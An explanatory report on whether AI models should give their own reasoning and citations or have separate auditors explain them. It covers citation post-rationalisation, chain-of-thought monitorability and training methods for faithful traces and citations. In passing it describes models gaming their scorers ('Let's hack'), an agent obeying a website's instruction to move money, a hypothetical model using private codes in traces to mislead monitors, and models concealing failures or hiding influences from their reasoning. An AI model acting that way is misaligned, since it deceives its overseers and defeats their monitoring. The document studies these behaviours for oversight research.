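# Built-in or After-the-Fact Explanation: Should an AI Model Show Its Own Reasoning and Sources, or Should a Separate Auditor Supply Them?

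## What built-in and after-the-fact explanations are

An AI system's answer can come with an explanation: the reasoning behind it, the sources for it, or the part of the input that most affected it. A built-in explanation comes from the model itself as it answers. The model writes out its reasoning before it reaches a conclusion, or adds a citation to each sentence as it writes. A post hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation comes later, usually from a separate system called an auditor. An auditor here is software that examines a model's answer, reasoning or internals and reports on them. The model it examines is called the target model.

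The models in this report are language models, which are neural networks that produce text in small pieces called tokens, predicting each one from all the text before it. To make a prediction, a model turns the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Each layer transforms its input using the model's weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The weights contain everything the model has learned, from grammar to pharmacology.

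Many models now write at length before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the model can use it like notes when generating later tokens. Many models also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then draw on the passages, its weights or both, and the wording of the answer doesn't show which it used.

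Developers increasingly train models by reward. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program grades the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This improves what the scorer checks, but not necessarily anything else. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, note that search agents earn their reward when the final answer is right, whether or not the passage they cite is the one they used.

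### The warfarin question

For example, suppose a patient takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and a carer asks an AI assistant whether the patient may take ibuprofen for a headache. A search step retrieves five passages. Passage 2, from a page on drug interactions, warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin. The other four are about doses, diet and blood tests. In its reasoning trace, the model reviews the passages, identifies the warning in passage 2 and infers that the two drugs should not be taken together. It then answers no, gives the bleeding risk as the reason, and cites passage 2.

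Nobody could tell from reading the exchange, but the model had learned about this interaction in training and answered from that. It used passage 2 only as something suitable to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation, and gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" from memory when asked for the capital of Germany, then cites a document that happens to agree. Khan and Bhuyan tested a small open model on questions based on Wikipedia and estimated that roughly one citation in seven was post-rationalised.

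In the built-in explanation, which consists of the trace and the citation, the answer comes from passage 2. An auditor's report would depend on its method. An auditor that compares the sentence with passage 2 would report that the passage supports the claim, which is true but does not show what caused the answer. Another auditor might use ablation, which means removing part of an input, or of a network, and measuring how the output changes. It might delete passage 2, run the model again and get the same "no", then delete all five passages and still get "no". This auditor would correctly report that the answer did not depend on the passages. The trace and the citation therefore misstate the cause, although every medical statement in them is right.

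If ablating passage 2 leaves the answer unchanged, the model can answer without the passage, but it may still have used it. A model may have two ways to reach the same answer and rely on the passage whenever it is present. In the invented case, the true cause is given. With a real model, an auditor would also want to see the activations before ruling the passage out.

### Justification and causal explanation

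The word "explanation" can mean a justification, which shows that good evidence supports a claim, or a causal explanation, which identifies what made the model produce that claim rather than another. The carer mostly needs a justification, and passage 2 is a good one. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the assistant also needs a causal explanation, because a model that answers from memory may not respond to new evidence. If the guidance on another drug changes and the search step fetches the new version, the model may still give the old advice and cite the new guidance as its source.

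*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu's definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes how the target model reached its decision, whether or not it contains a sound argument for the right answer. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton observes that people, too, may use different processes to decide and to explain. He gives the example of college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has often disguised discrimination.

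Four properties follow from the distinction, and the warfarin answer scores differently on each.

| Property | Question | The warfarin answer |
|---|---|---|
| Citation correctness | Does the cited source support the statement? | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation reflect what actually produced the answer? | No; the answer came from training |
| Plausibility | Does the explanation convince a reader? | Yes |
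| Monitorability | Can an observer detect a given property, here reliance on memory, from what it gets to see? | Not from the text alone; reruns without the passages would help |

Plausibility and faithfulness are the easiest to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with an explanation doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. They also argue that faithfulness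 should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

Monitorability depends on the observer as much as on the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models grade a target model's analyses of computer code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model tested, the jury's grades matched human grades in 42% of cases, below the 53% it would have matched by always picking the most common grade. In a second experiment, the target model sometimes changed its answer after a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor could tell the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but this success was modest because a rule that used only final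 answers did as well. Seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact cause, so it remained unknown whether the traces were faithful. Together, the two experiments give reason not to infer monitorability from faithfulness, or the reverse.

### What an observer gets to see

Li and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers, from closest to the model's computation to furthest from it. The first tier is the activations and the causal pathways through them. The second is the raw reasoning trace, which is the tokens exactly as the model wrote them. The third is a processed trace, such as a summary of the model's thinking that a provider may release in place of the original. The fourth is the explanation the user sees.

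Each step outward can lose information. Suppose the raw trace in the warfarin case had opened by remarking that this is a well-known interaction, before mentioning any passages. That would hint to a reader that the answer came from memory. A summary stating that the assistant checked the passages and found a warning would remove the hint and make the reasoning look more orderly than it was. Li and colleagues expect summaries to drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and user-facing text to put clarity, company policy or persuasion ahead of accuracy. However, they had access only to the two inner tiers, so their expectations about losses further out are well argued but not measured.

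An auditor's methods also depend on its tier of access. An auditor with access to the model's activations can look inside the network for a drug-interaction memory. One outside the company that runs the model may have only inputs and outputs, and in that case it can only vary the question or the passages and see how the output changes.

### From MYCIN to LIME and SHAP

People wanted programs to explain their reasoning before modern neural networks existed. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, gave doctors advice on infections by chaining together if-then rules collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, describes its explanation facility. When MYCIN displayed a question about whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed the reason for the question,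 which was to help determine the category of the organism, along with the three facts it had already established and an English version of the rule it was trying to apply. If the doctor typed HOW beside one of those facts, MYCIN displayed the rule used to establish it, or "You said so" if the doctor had entered the fact. MYCIN could do this because it kept a history tree, a record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried, and which rules had failed and why.

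These explanations gave the real cause but often lacked a justification. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but had no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The warfarin citation has the opposite problem, because it gives good grounds but the wrong cause.

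A neural network has no list of rules to read, and researchers disagree about what to do about it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. The intrinsic camp builds models whose structure is itself the explanation, such as a small decision tree or a weighted sum of a few factors. Its best-known advocate, Cynthia Rudin, holds that high-stakes decisions call for such models. The post hoc camp takes a finished model of any kind and explains it from outside. Lipton puts the contrast as two questions: how does the model work, and what else can it tell me?

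*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of two post hoc methods that became standard. LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. It looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f near this input, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. For a diagnosis of flu, the output might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The paper also applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as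 "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on religion.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides a prediction among the input features using a rule from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order. In a made-up example, a model predicts a patient's bleeding risk as 2% with neither warfarin nor ibuprofen, 6% with warfarin alone, 4% with ibuprofen alone and 14% with both. If warfarin is added first, it adds 4 points and ibuprofen adds 8. If ibuprofen is added first, it adds 2 and warfarin adds 10. The averages are 7 points for warfarin and 5 for ibuprofen, which together account for the full rise from 2% to 14%. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that share out a prediction by simple addition, only this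 one meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. Because most models cannot run on incomplete inputs, SHAP has to estimate what the model would predict with a feature missing.

Both methods identify which inputs matter, but not the computation that links inputs to outputs, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Applied to the warfarin assistant, such a method might well show that passage 2 carried little weight, but not how the network arrived at "no" without it. Explaining that requires studying the network's activations, where the survey separates description from intervention. Finding that the activations encode "bleeding risk" is a description. If researchers then intervene by removing that pattern and the answer changes, they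 have evidence that the model used it.

### Where the boundary blurs

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, doubt that the line between the two designs is clean ("ante-hoc" is their term for models that are interpretable from the start). A decision tree is transparent, but one with thousands of branches is unreadable. An algorithm can search the tree afterwards for a small change that would have altered the outcome, such as a slightly higher income on a loan application. That explanation is post hoc, but it is still guaranteed to be true because it comes directly from the tree. For Sokol and Vogt, where the information comes from matters more than when the explanation is produced.

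Both earlier examples support this point. MYCIN's explanation facility was a separate component that read a record of steps already taken, and its reports were accurate because the record was accurate. The warfarin citation was generated in the same pass as the answer, but the answer did not come from the cited source. "Built-in" and "post hoc" therefore describe when and how an explanation is produced, not whether it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same tests as any other claim.

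Some arrangements fall between the two designs. A model may write its answer first and add citations in a second step. These citations are post hoc even though the same model writes them, and Wallat and colleagues regard them as unfaithful by design because they cannot reflect a process that had already finished. Madsen and colleagues describe training a model so that an outside explanation method becomes accurate about it, for instance by teaching the model to handle inputs from which the method has removed features it marked as unnecessary. The explainer is still separate, but the model has been changed to suit it.

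The hardest case to classify is a model explaining its own answer afterwards. If the carer asks the assistant whether it really relied on passage 2, the reply is post hoc because the answer already exists. But no second system is involved, and as Madsen and colleagues point out, the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. This might let the assistant report something no outsider could find. It might equally reread its answer, see the citation, and infer that it must have used passage 2, which an outsider could also do.

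## The case for training models to show their reasoning

Anyone who uses one model to explain another has two models to understand, and the two will not always agree. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation matching the original model in every respect would be the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. If an explainer agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person reading one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

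A simple model can closely match another model's predictions and still misrepresent how that model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS closely even if COMPAS itself never uses it. Rudin would call such models summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

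Rudin proposes building models that people can read from the start. A list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the model and correcting the data brought significant gains. Rudin limits the claim that readable models are no less accurate mainly to structured data, where each column records something meaningful, such as age or number of arrests.

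Language models fall outside that limit. No short list of rules can answer a carer's question about warfarin in fluent English, so the remedy doesn't work for them. The objection to second models still applies to an auditor that imitates the target model, as LIME does around a single input. It is a weak objection to an auditor that only checks whether passage 2 supports a sentence, because that auditor makes no claim about the target's computation. It also applies to the reasoning trace, since a few hundred words can't reproduce billions of arithmetic operations. But the model computes its later tokens from the trace, which it doesn't do with an imitation. How much this advantage matters depends on whether the model could have reached its answer without the trace.

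### Reasoning that has to pass through text

Nearly all frontier models are transformers. When a transformer computes a token, activations pass through its layers in order, from first to last. Information from a late layer can get back to an early one only through text, because each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer when it computes the next.

Suppose a model has to start with 7, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 101, and repeat. The results are 49, 78, 24, 71, and each step depends on the previous result. The model's layers limit how many steps it can do in a single pass. But if it writes down 24, it can read the number back in and continue for as long as it has room to write. The 24 in its trace is then part of the computation, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

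Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this using the trace as working memory. They conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must put some of its reasoning into the trace, and that people can understand that reasoning by default. The architecture supports only the first claim. The second depends on training, because a model that learned language from human text tends to use words as people do, although nothing in the architecture stops it from giving them other meanings.

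Complexity theory supports the architectural half of the case. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems without a reasoning trace. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. In the paper's experiments, traces greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, especially in models with few layers. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a trace adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input's length.

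Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify how much a model can do between one written token and the next. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that contains no readable step. For example, adding four numbers has depth two, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many weights but only about 2.6 times the depth, so hidden steps increase much more slowly than weights as a transformer gets bigger.

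A different architecture could quickly add reasoning steps that people can't read. Some experimental models feed their activations straight back into the first layer in place of written tokens, which lets them reason at length without producing text. The number of unreadable steps also depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces text by refining a whole draft over several rounds. Its longest chain of unreadable steps is 1.1 times as long as that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if readers can understand the information passed between rounds, and 28.6 times as long if they can't.

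Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for such cases. A step counts as readable if training on human text gave its outputs their meaning, and developers have since neither added new kinds of output nor modified the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. By this rule, opaque serial depth has grown slowly in models with public weights. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. However, their measure ignores ordinary reward training, so a model can have low depth and still write traces that nobody can follow.

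There is also some experimental support for necessity. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that monitors had missed things in earlier studies because the models didn't need their reasoning traces. When a task does need the trace, they argued, a monitor can read the reasoning from it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) report knowing of only two earlier sets of experiments in which the trace was demonstrably necessary, one by Emmons's team. Monitors did perfectly or almost perfectly in both.

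### Easy tasks and unstated influences

The model can recall the answer to the warfarin question in one pass, so it needs no working memory. The argument from necessity therefore doesn't show that the trace is faithful, since the trace can be a rationalisation of an answer the model already has. Many everyday questions to an assistant are like this. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require a trace as models become able to do more within their activations.

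Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity, as opposed to a necessity, and give examples of its value. Models that exploited a flaw in their scoring have written "Let's hack" in their traces, and others have written that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in practical settings, monitors that can read traces outperform monitors that see only a model's actions. This propensity can disappear, though, and on an easy task an innocent-looking trace is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

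Bürger and colleagues found a gap on hard tasks too. They asked small open models to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. To ensure the trace was necessary, they kept only cases that the model diagnosed correctly less than 1% of the time when forced to answer immediately. They then deleted one item from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared large samples of traces written with and without it. If a model is right 50% of the time with the item and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers depend on the item, since (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.20.

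By this calculation, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of one model's correct answers, and a record entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason. To test whether the model worked through the laboratory values in writing and added the effect of sex only at the end, Bürger and colleagues inserted the missing item at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore acted earlier, by shifting the written reasoning without appearing in it.

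These results narrow the argument from necessity but don't refute it. If a task takes many dependent steps, some of those steps have to appear in the trace, but a small bias in how the model takes each step need not appear. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible once the model has to spend many consecutive tokens working mainly on it, which would make a trace better evidence of a long plan than of a slight bias. They did not test this, and their largest model had 31 billion weights.

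### How training makes a trace readable or unreadable

When a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a task, some of that reasoning will be in the trace, but training determines whether people can read it. Initial training on human text gives the model human writing habits, and reward training then changes those habits according to what the scorer checks.

Most scorers for reasoning tasks check only the final answer. Korbak and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model has no incentive to make its reasoning trace look good, so the trace may contain things that would lose reward if they appeared in the answer. But the model also has no incentive to keep the trace legible. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewards for the answer alone set no limit on how far a model's writing can drift from human language. The expected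 reward depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, summed over all possible traces, so the wording of the traces does not itself affect the reward. Fine-tuning on example traces does limit drift, because it keeps the model close to a fixed body of text.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem is only limited evidence against legible reasoning, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as traces. A model that puts all its probability on the best answer has drifted from human behaviour even if its trace has not changed. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a typical human trace followed by the right answer would mean that the words in the trace had changed meaning. They don't calculate how much drift a useful level of reward requires, and they accept that for some tasks it may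 be very little.

Evidence from practice is mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained mainly with such rewards, mixed English and Chinese in traces that were hard to read. A penalty for mixing languages made them more readable but somewhat reduced performance. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that this sort of training can unintentionally make traces more informative to a monitor. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and harder test questions consistently had less monitorable traces. This complicates the argument from necessity, since the difficulty that forces a model to write more down doesn't make its writing easier to follow.

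Developers also penalise long traces, because every token costs money and takes time. A model under such a penalty learns to leave out whatever it can do without, including steps that a reader needs. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer traces are typically more monitorable, which suggests that the penalty may make traces harder to monitor. The missing steps can be hard to notice because, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a trace can be coherent from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility (whether a person can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output).

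Training models to show their reasoning requires a reward that depends on the connection between a reasoning trace and its output, regardless of how the trace looks. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding traces for looking clear, valid or safe may produce traces that look right but no longer reflect how the model decides.

### A reward for informative traces

Conditional mutual information measures such a connection. For a prompt X, a trace Z and an output O, it is written I(O; Z | X), and it is the average amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt. It is zero if the model would give the same output whatever the trace contained.

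Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed rewarding a model for I(O; Z | X), the information its reasoning trace Z gives about its output O beyond what the prompt X gives. They also worked out what this reward can guarantee. Suppose an observer wants to detect some property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Seeing the trace as well as the prompt can raise the best possible observer's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)), so if the trace adds 0.02 units of information about Y, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. Any gain requires I(O; Z | X) to be above zero, but that isn't enough, because the trace may be informative only about some other feature of the output. I(O; Z | X) can also be above zero when the trace merely rationalises a settled answer or quotes it.

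A second paper from members of the same team, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turns the measure into a separate stage of training. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces, each followed by an output. The procedure then calculates how probable each output would have been after every one of the n traces. The reward for trace zᵢ and its output oᵢ is:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

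Here π(o | x, z) is the probability the model gives to output o after prompt x and trace z, and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The reward is high when an output is much more probable after its own trace than after the average trace for the same prompt.

Suppose the output is one token and there are two sampled traces. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the trace is uninformative, the output is equally probable after both and the reward is log 1, or 0. If the output has a probability of 0.1 after its own trace and 0.9 after the other, the reward is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61.

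For the warfarin assistant, the formula would give almost no reward to a trace if the assistant answered "no" from memory and the trace had no effect on the answer. But it would also give almost no reward if every sampled trace honestly showed the assistant reasoning from passage 2 to the same "no" in the same words, because each trace would make that answer equally probable. The reward depends on how well a trace distinguishes the output from others the model might have given, not on whether the trace is honest.

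Anwar and colleagues make two additions. A model could raise its average reward by making its most informative traces even more informative without improving the worst ones. The procedure therefore concentrates on the least informative 75%. Within each group of traces, it caps rewards at the level that separates the top quarter from the rest, so making a trace more informative beyond that level brings no extra reward.

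The other addition deals with private codes. A model could learn to write "general solution" before programs that only hard-code the test answers, and "hard-coded solution" before general ones. Each trace would predict its program perfectly and so earn a high reward, but it would mislead everyone who read it. The overall mix of programs might not change, so a rule that only kept that mix close to the original would not prevent the swapped labels.

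Anwar and colleagues instead penalise changes in what the model writes after a given trace. They measure these changes with χ² divergence, which squares the change in each possible output's probability, divides it by the original probability, and adds up the results. Suppose that after a certain trace the original model wrote a general program with probability 0.9 and a hard-coded one with probability 0.1. Swapping the two probabilities gives a divergence of 0.64/0.9 + 0.64/0.1, or about 7.1. A shift to 0.95 and 0.05 gives less than 0.03. The training procedure sets a limit on this divergence, 0.5 or 1 in the experiment described below, and increases the weight of the penalty whenever the model exceeds it. This makes a private code harder to develop, though not impossible. The model can still change which traces it writes, as long as each trace keeps roughly its old meaning.

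The procedure doesn't require people to label bad behaviour or a monitor to grade the traces. Anwar and colleagues consider this a safeguard because the reward isn't based on any particular monitor that the model could evade.

### Repairing compressed traces

In their main test of legibility, Anwar and colleagues damaged a model's traces and tried to repair them. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, for 200 steps on graduate-level science questions. They penalized responses longer than the median, but only when all eight sampled responses to a question were correct. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of similar questions, the median trace shrank from 881 tokens to 261. Another language model graded each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. The monitorability score, the geometric mean of the two grades, fell from 3.794 to 3.480.

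Training with the new reward raised the score to 3.657, recovering 56.3% of the loss, while the median trace grew only to 384 tokens, which keeps 80.2% of the savings. When only the worst of four traces for each question was counted, the model recovered 60.8% of the loss. Its traces also improved on two other tests, MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and AIME, a mathematics competition, although it received no further training on them.

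| Test | Lost mean monitorability recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy: original, compressed, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4%, 44.3%, 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6%, 75.5%, 76.7% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9%, 58.8%, 64.2% |

One AIME problem involves counting the points where a curve meets the horizontal axis strictly between two endpoints. The compressed model assumed that one family of solutions had ten members, like most of the others, without accounting for the excluded endpoints, and answered 150. The repaired model worked through that family separately, found nine, and correctly answered 149. On an MMLU-Pro question, both models chose the right option, but in their reasoning traces the compressed model dismissed the alternatives in a few words, while the repaired model checked each one.

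Both additions to the reward improved monitorability. When the researchers rewarded average information instead of concentrating on the weaker traces, monitorability was lower in every comparison. When they removed the penalty on private codes, monitorability was also lower, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell to 27.4%, and the average trace grew to 1,931 tokens.

The repair was only partial, as the table shows. On AIME, the model regained less than a quarter of the lost monitorability and remained almost 14 percentage points less accurate than the original. A much simpler method, rewarding each additional token in the trace, was also competitive here, so some of the improvement may come from writing more. When Anwar and colleagues compared only traces of similar length, between 202 and 442 tokens, the repaired model still scored higher, but only slightly (3.50 to 3.40). In their other experiments,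 the length reward usually did much worse than the new one. The new reward also made failures easier to detect in models that had learned to conceal them.

A reasoning trace can get higher grades for legibility and coverage without influencing the answer. To test for that influence, Anwar and colleagues looked for stretches of a trace that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. They found such stretches in 37.4% of the compressed model's traces and 41.9% of the repaired model's, a difference within the margin of error.

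The reward also does little to favor reasoning over a bare answer. On 50 science questions, the researchers replaced each trace with a statement of the final answer, and the average reward was 0.103 per output token, against 0.100 for the original reasoning. Keeping the reasoning and adding the answer at the end scored 0.105, but the differences are all within the margin of error. In practice, the model still kept reasoning, and monitorability barely changed when the researchers deleted the copied answers they found. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the model keeps reasoning because of habits from training on human text, perhaps with help from the χ² penalty.

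## The case for training models to cite their sources

A carer who gets the warfarin answer without a citation has to trust it or search from scratch. With a citation, even a carer who distrusts the assistant can open passage 2 and read the warning. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, and add that a short quote is quicker to check than a link to a whole web page.

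A model that cites as it writes still has the activations it computed while producing the sentence, and these may contain some information about which passage it drew on. An auditor that sees only the finished text has to look for passages that match it. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, argue on similar grounds that citations from the model itself can be more faithful than those a separate system finds. But this advantage depends on whether training teaches the model to use that information. If the model only learns to cite whichever passage resembles its sentence, an outside auditor could do the same.

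### Learning from examples of cited answers

Menick and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, built GopherCite, a model with 280 billion weights that answers a question and attaches a quote from a web page. They lacked good training examples, so they prompted an existing model to write tens of thousands of candidates using pages from Google Search. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote fully supported it. The researchers used about 5,000 good examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. Raters also chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those preferences. They then used its scores as the reward for further training.

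The software restricted GopherCite's quotes to exact text from the retrieved pages, so it could choose a poor quote but not invent one. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure of, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues warn that a claim can have a supporting quote and still be false. GopherCite also writes its answer before finding a quote to go with it, and the researchers made no attempt to ensure that the quote was the reason for the answer.

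*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human raters with an automatic pipeline for questions about long documents. A large model, GLM-4, writes a question and answer about a document. The pipeline uses each sentence of the answer to retrieve 128-token chunks of the document. GLM-4 then matches chunks to the statements they support and identifies the relevant sentences. The pipeline discards any answer with citations for fewer than 20% of its statements. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the resulting 44,600 examples. Given a document with numbered sentences and a question, the trained models write each statement followed by the numbers of its supporting sentences, in one pass.

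This work often measures citation recall, the share of statements that their citations support, and citation precision, the share of citations that are relevant to their statements. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A model could still score well by citing the whole document for every statement, so Zhang and colleagues also track the average length of the cited text. With GPT-4o as the judge, the LongCite model with 8 billion weights had an average F1 of 72.0, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o prompted with one example and 19.7 for the public chat version of the same small model. On a sample of responses, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human annotators on 75% of recall decisions and 89% of precision decisions.

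Prompting a model to cite can also make its answers worse. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to add citations. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect. The small model scored 71.7 after training on answers with citations and 67.6 after training on the same answers without them. From reading the responses, Zhang and colleagues suggest that sentence numbers help the model keep track of which parts of the document it has covered.

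LongCite's pipeline added citations to the training examples after GLM-4 had written the answers. The examples therefore train a model to find sentences that support a statement, but they don't record which sentences GLM-4 used to write it. The trained model became better at finding supporting sentences than the pipeline, which had an F1 of 65.8.

### Rewarding each citation

Imitation also gives the model no feedback on its own mistakes. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, start with a model that has learned to cite by imitating ChatGPT. It receives a question and five retrieved passages and writes an answer with citations, which a scoring program then grades in three ways:

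- For each key fact on a list that comes with the question, the model gains 0.2 if its answer includes the fact and loses 0.2 if not.
- For each sentence, it gains 0.2 if the cited passages support the sentence and loses 0.2 if not. A separate model trained to judge whether one text implies another makes this decision.
- For each citation, it gains 0.2 if the passage helps to support the sentence and loses 0.2 if not.

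Suppose the warfarin assistant writes that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, citing passage 2. It then writes that the carer should watch for bruising, but cites a passage about diet. If the bleeding risk is the only key fact on the list, the answer gains 0.2 for including it. The first sentence and its citation gain 0.2 each, and the second sentence and its citation lose 0.2 each. The total is 0.2, but the model couldn't learn from the total alone which sentence was at fault. Huang and colleagues therefore attach each reward to the end of the sentence or citation that earned it. They also use the scores to choose among alternative continuations as the model writes, and fine-tune it on the best complete answers.

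Using both methods, the researchers raised citation precision from 68.0% to 76.3% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 60.2% on another, made up mostly of how and why questions. Citation recall rose by 3 and 11 percentage points. Rewarding individual sentences and citations worked better than giving the whole answer a single score in almost every comparison. When the researchers rewarded only key facts, answers grew longer and citation recall on the how-and-why questions fell from 61.3% to 41.1%. When they rewarded only citations, answers contained fewer of the key facts.

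In a small sample of the trained model's answers, most citation errors were misreadings of the cited passage. Nearly a third were irrelevant citations. Some of these occurred when no retrieved passage was relevant, and the model answered from memory but cited something anyway.

Developers now use citation rewards to train agents that search and write reports. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 60% of its citation reward for F1 and 40% for correct formatting. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) has a judge count the pieces of required evidence the citations cover and grade how redundant they are. *FineRef* (2026) also rewards a model for identifying and correcting the errors in its first attempt. Such rewards seem necessary because, according to *MCite-RL* (2026), citation precision rises slightly but soon levels off in a model trained without a citation reward, and keeps improving in a model trained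 with one.

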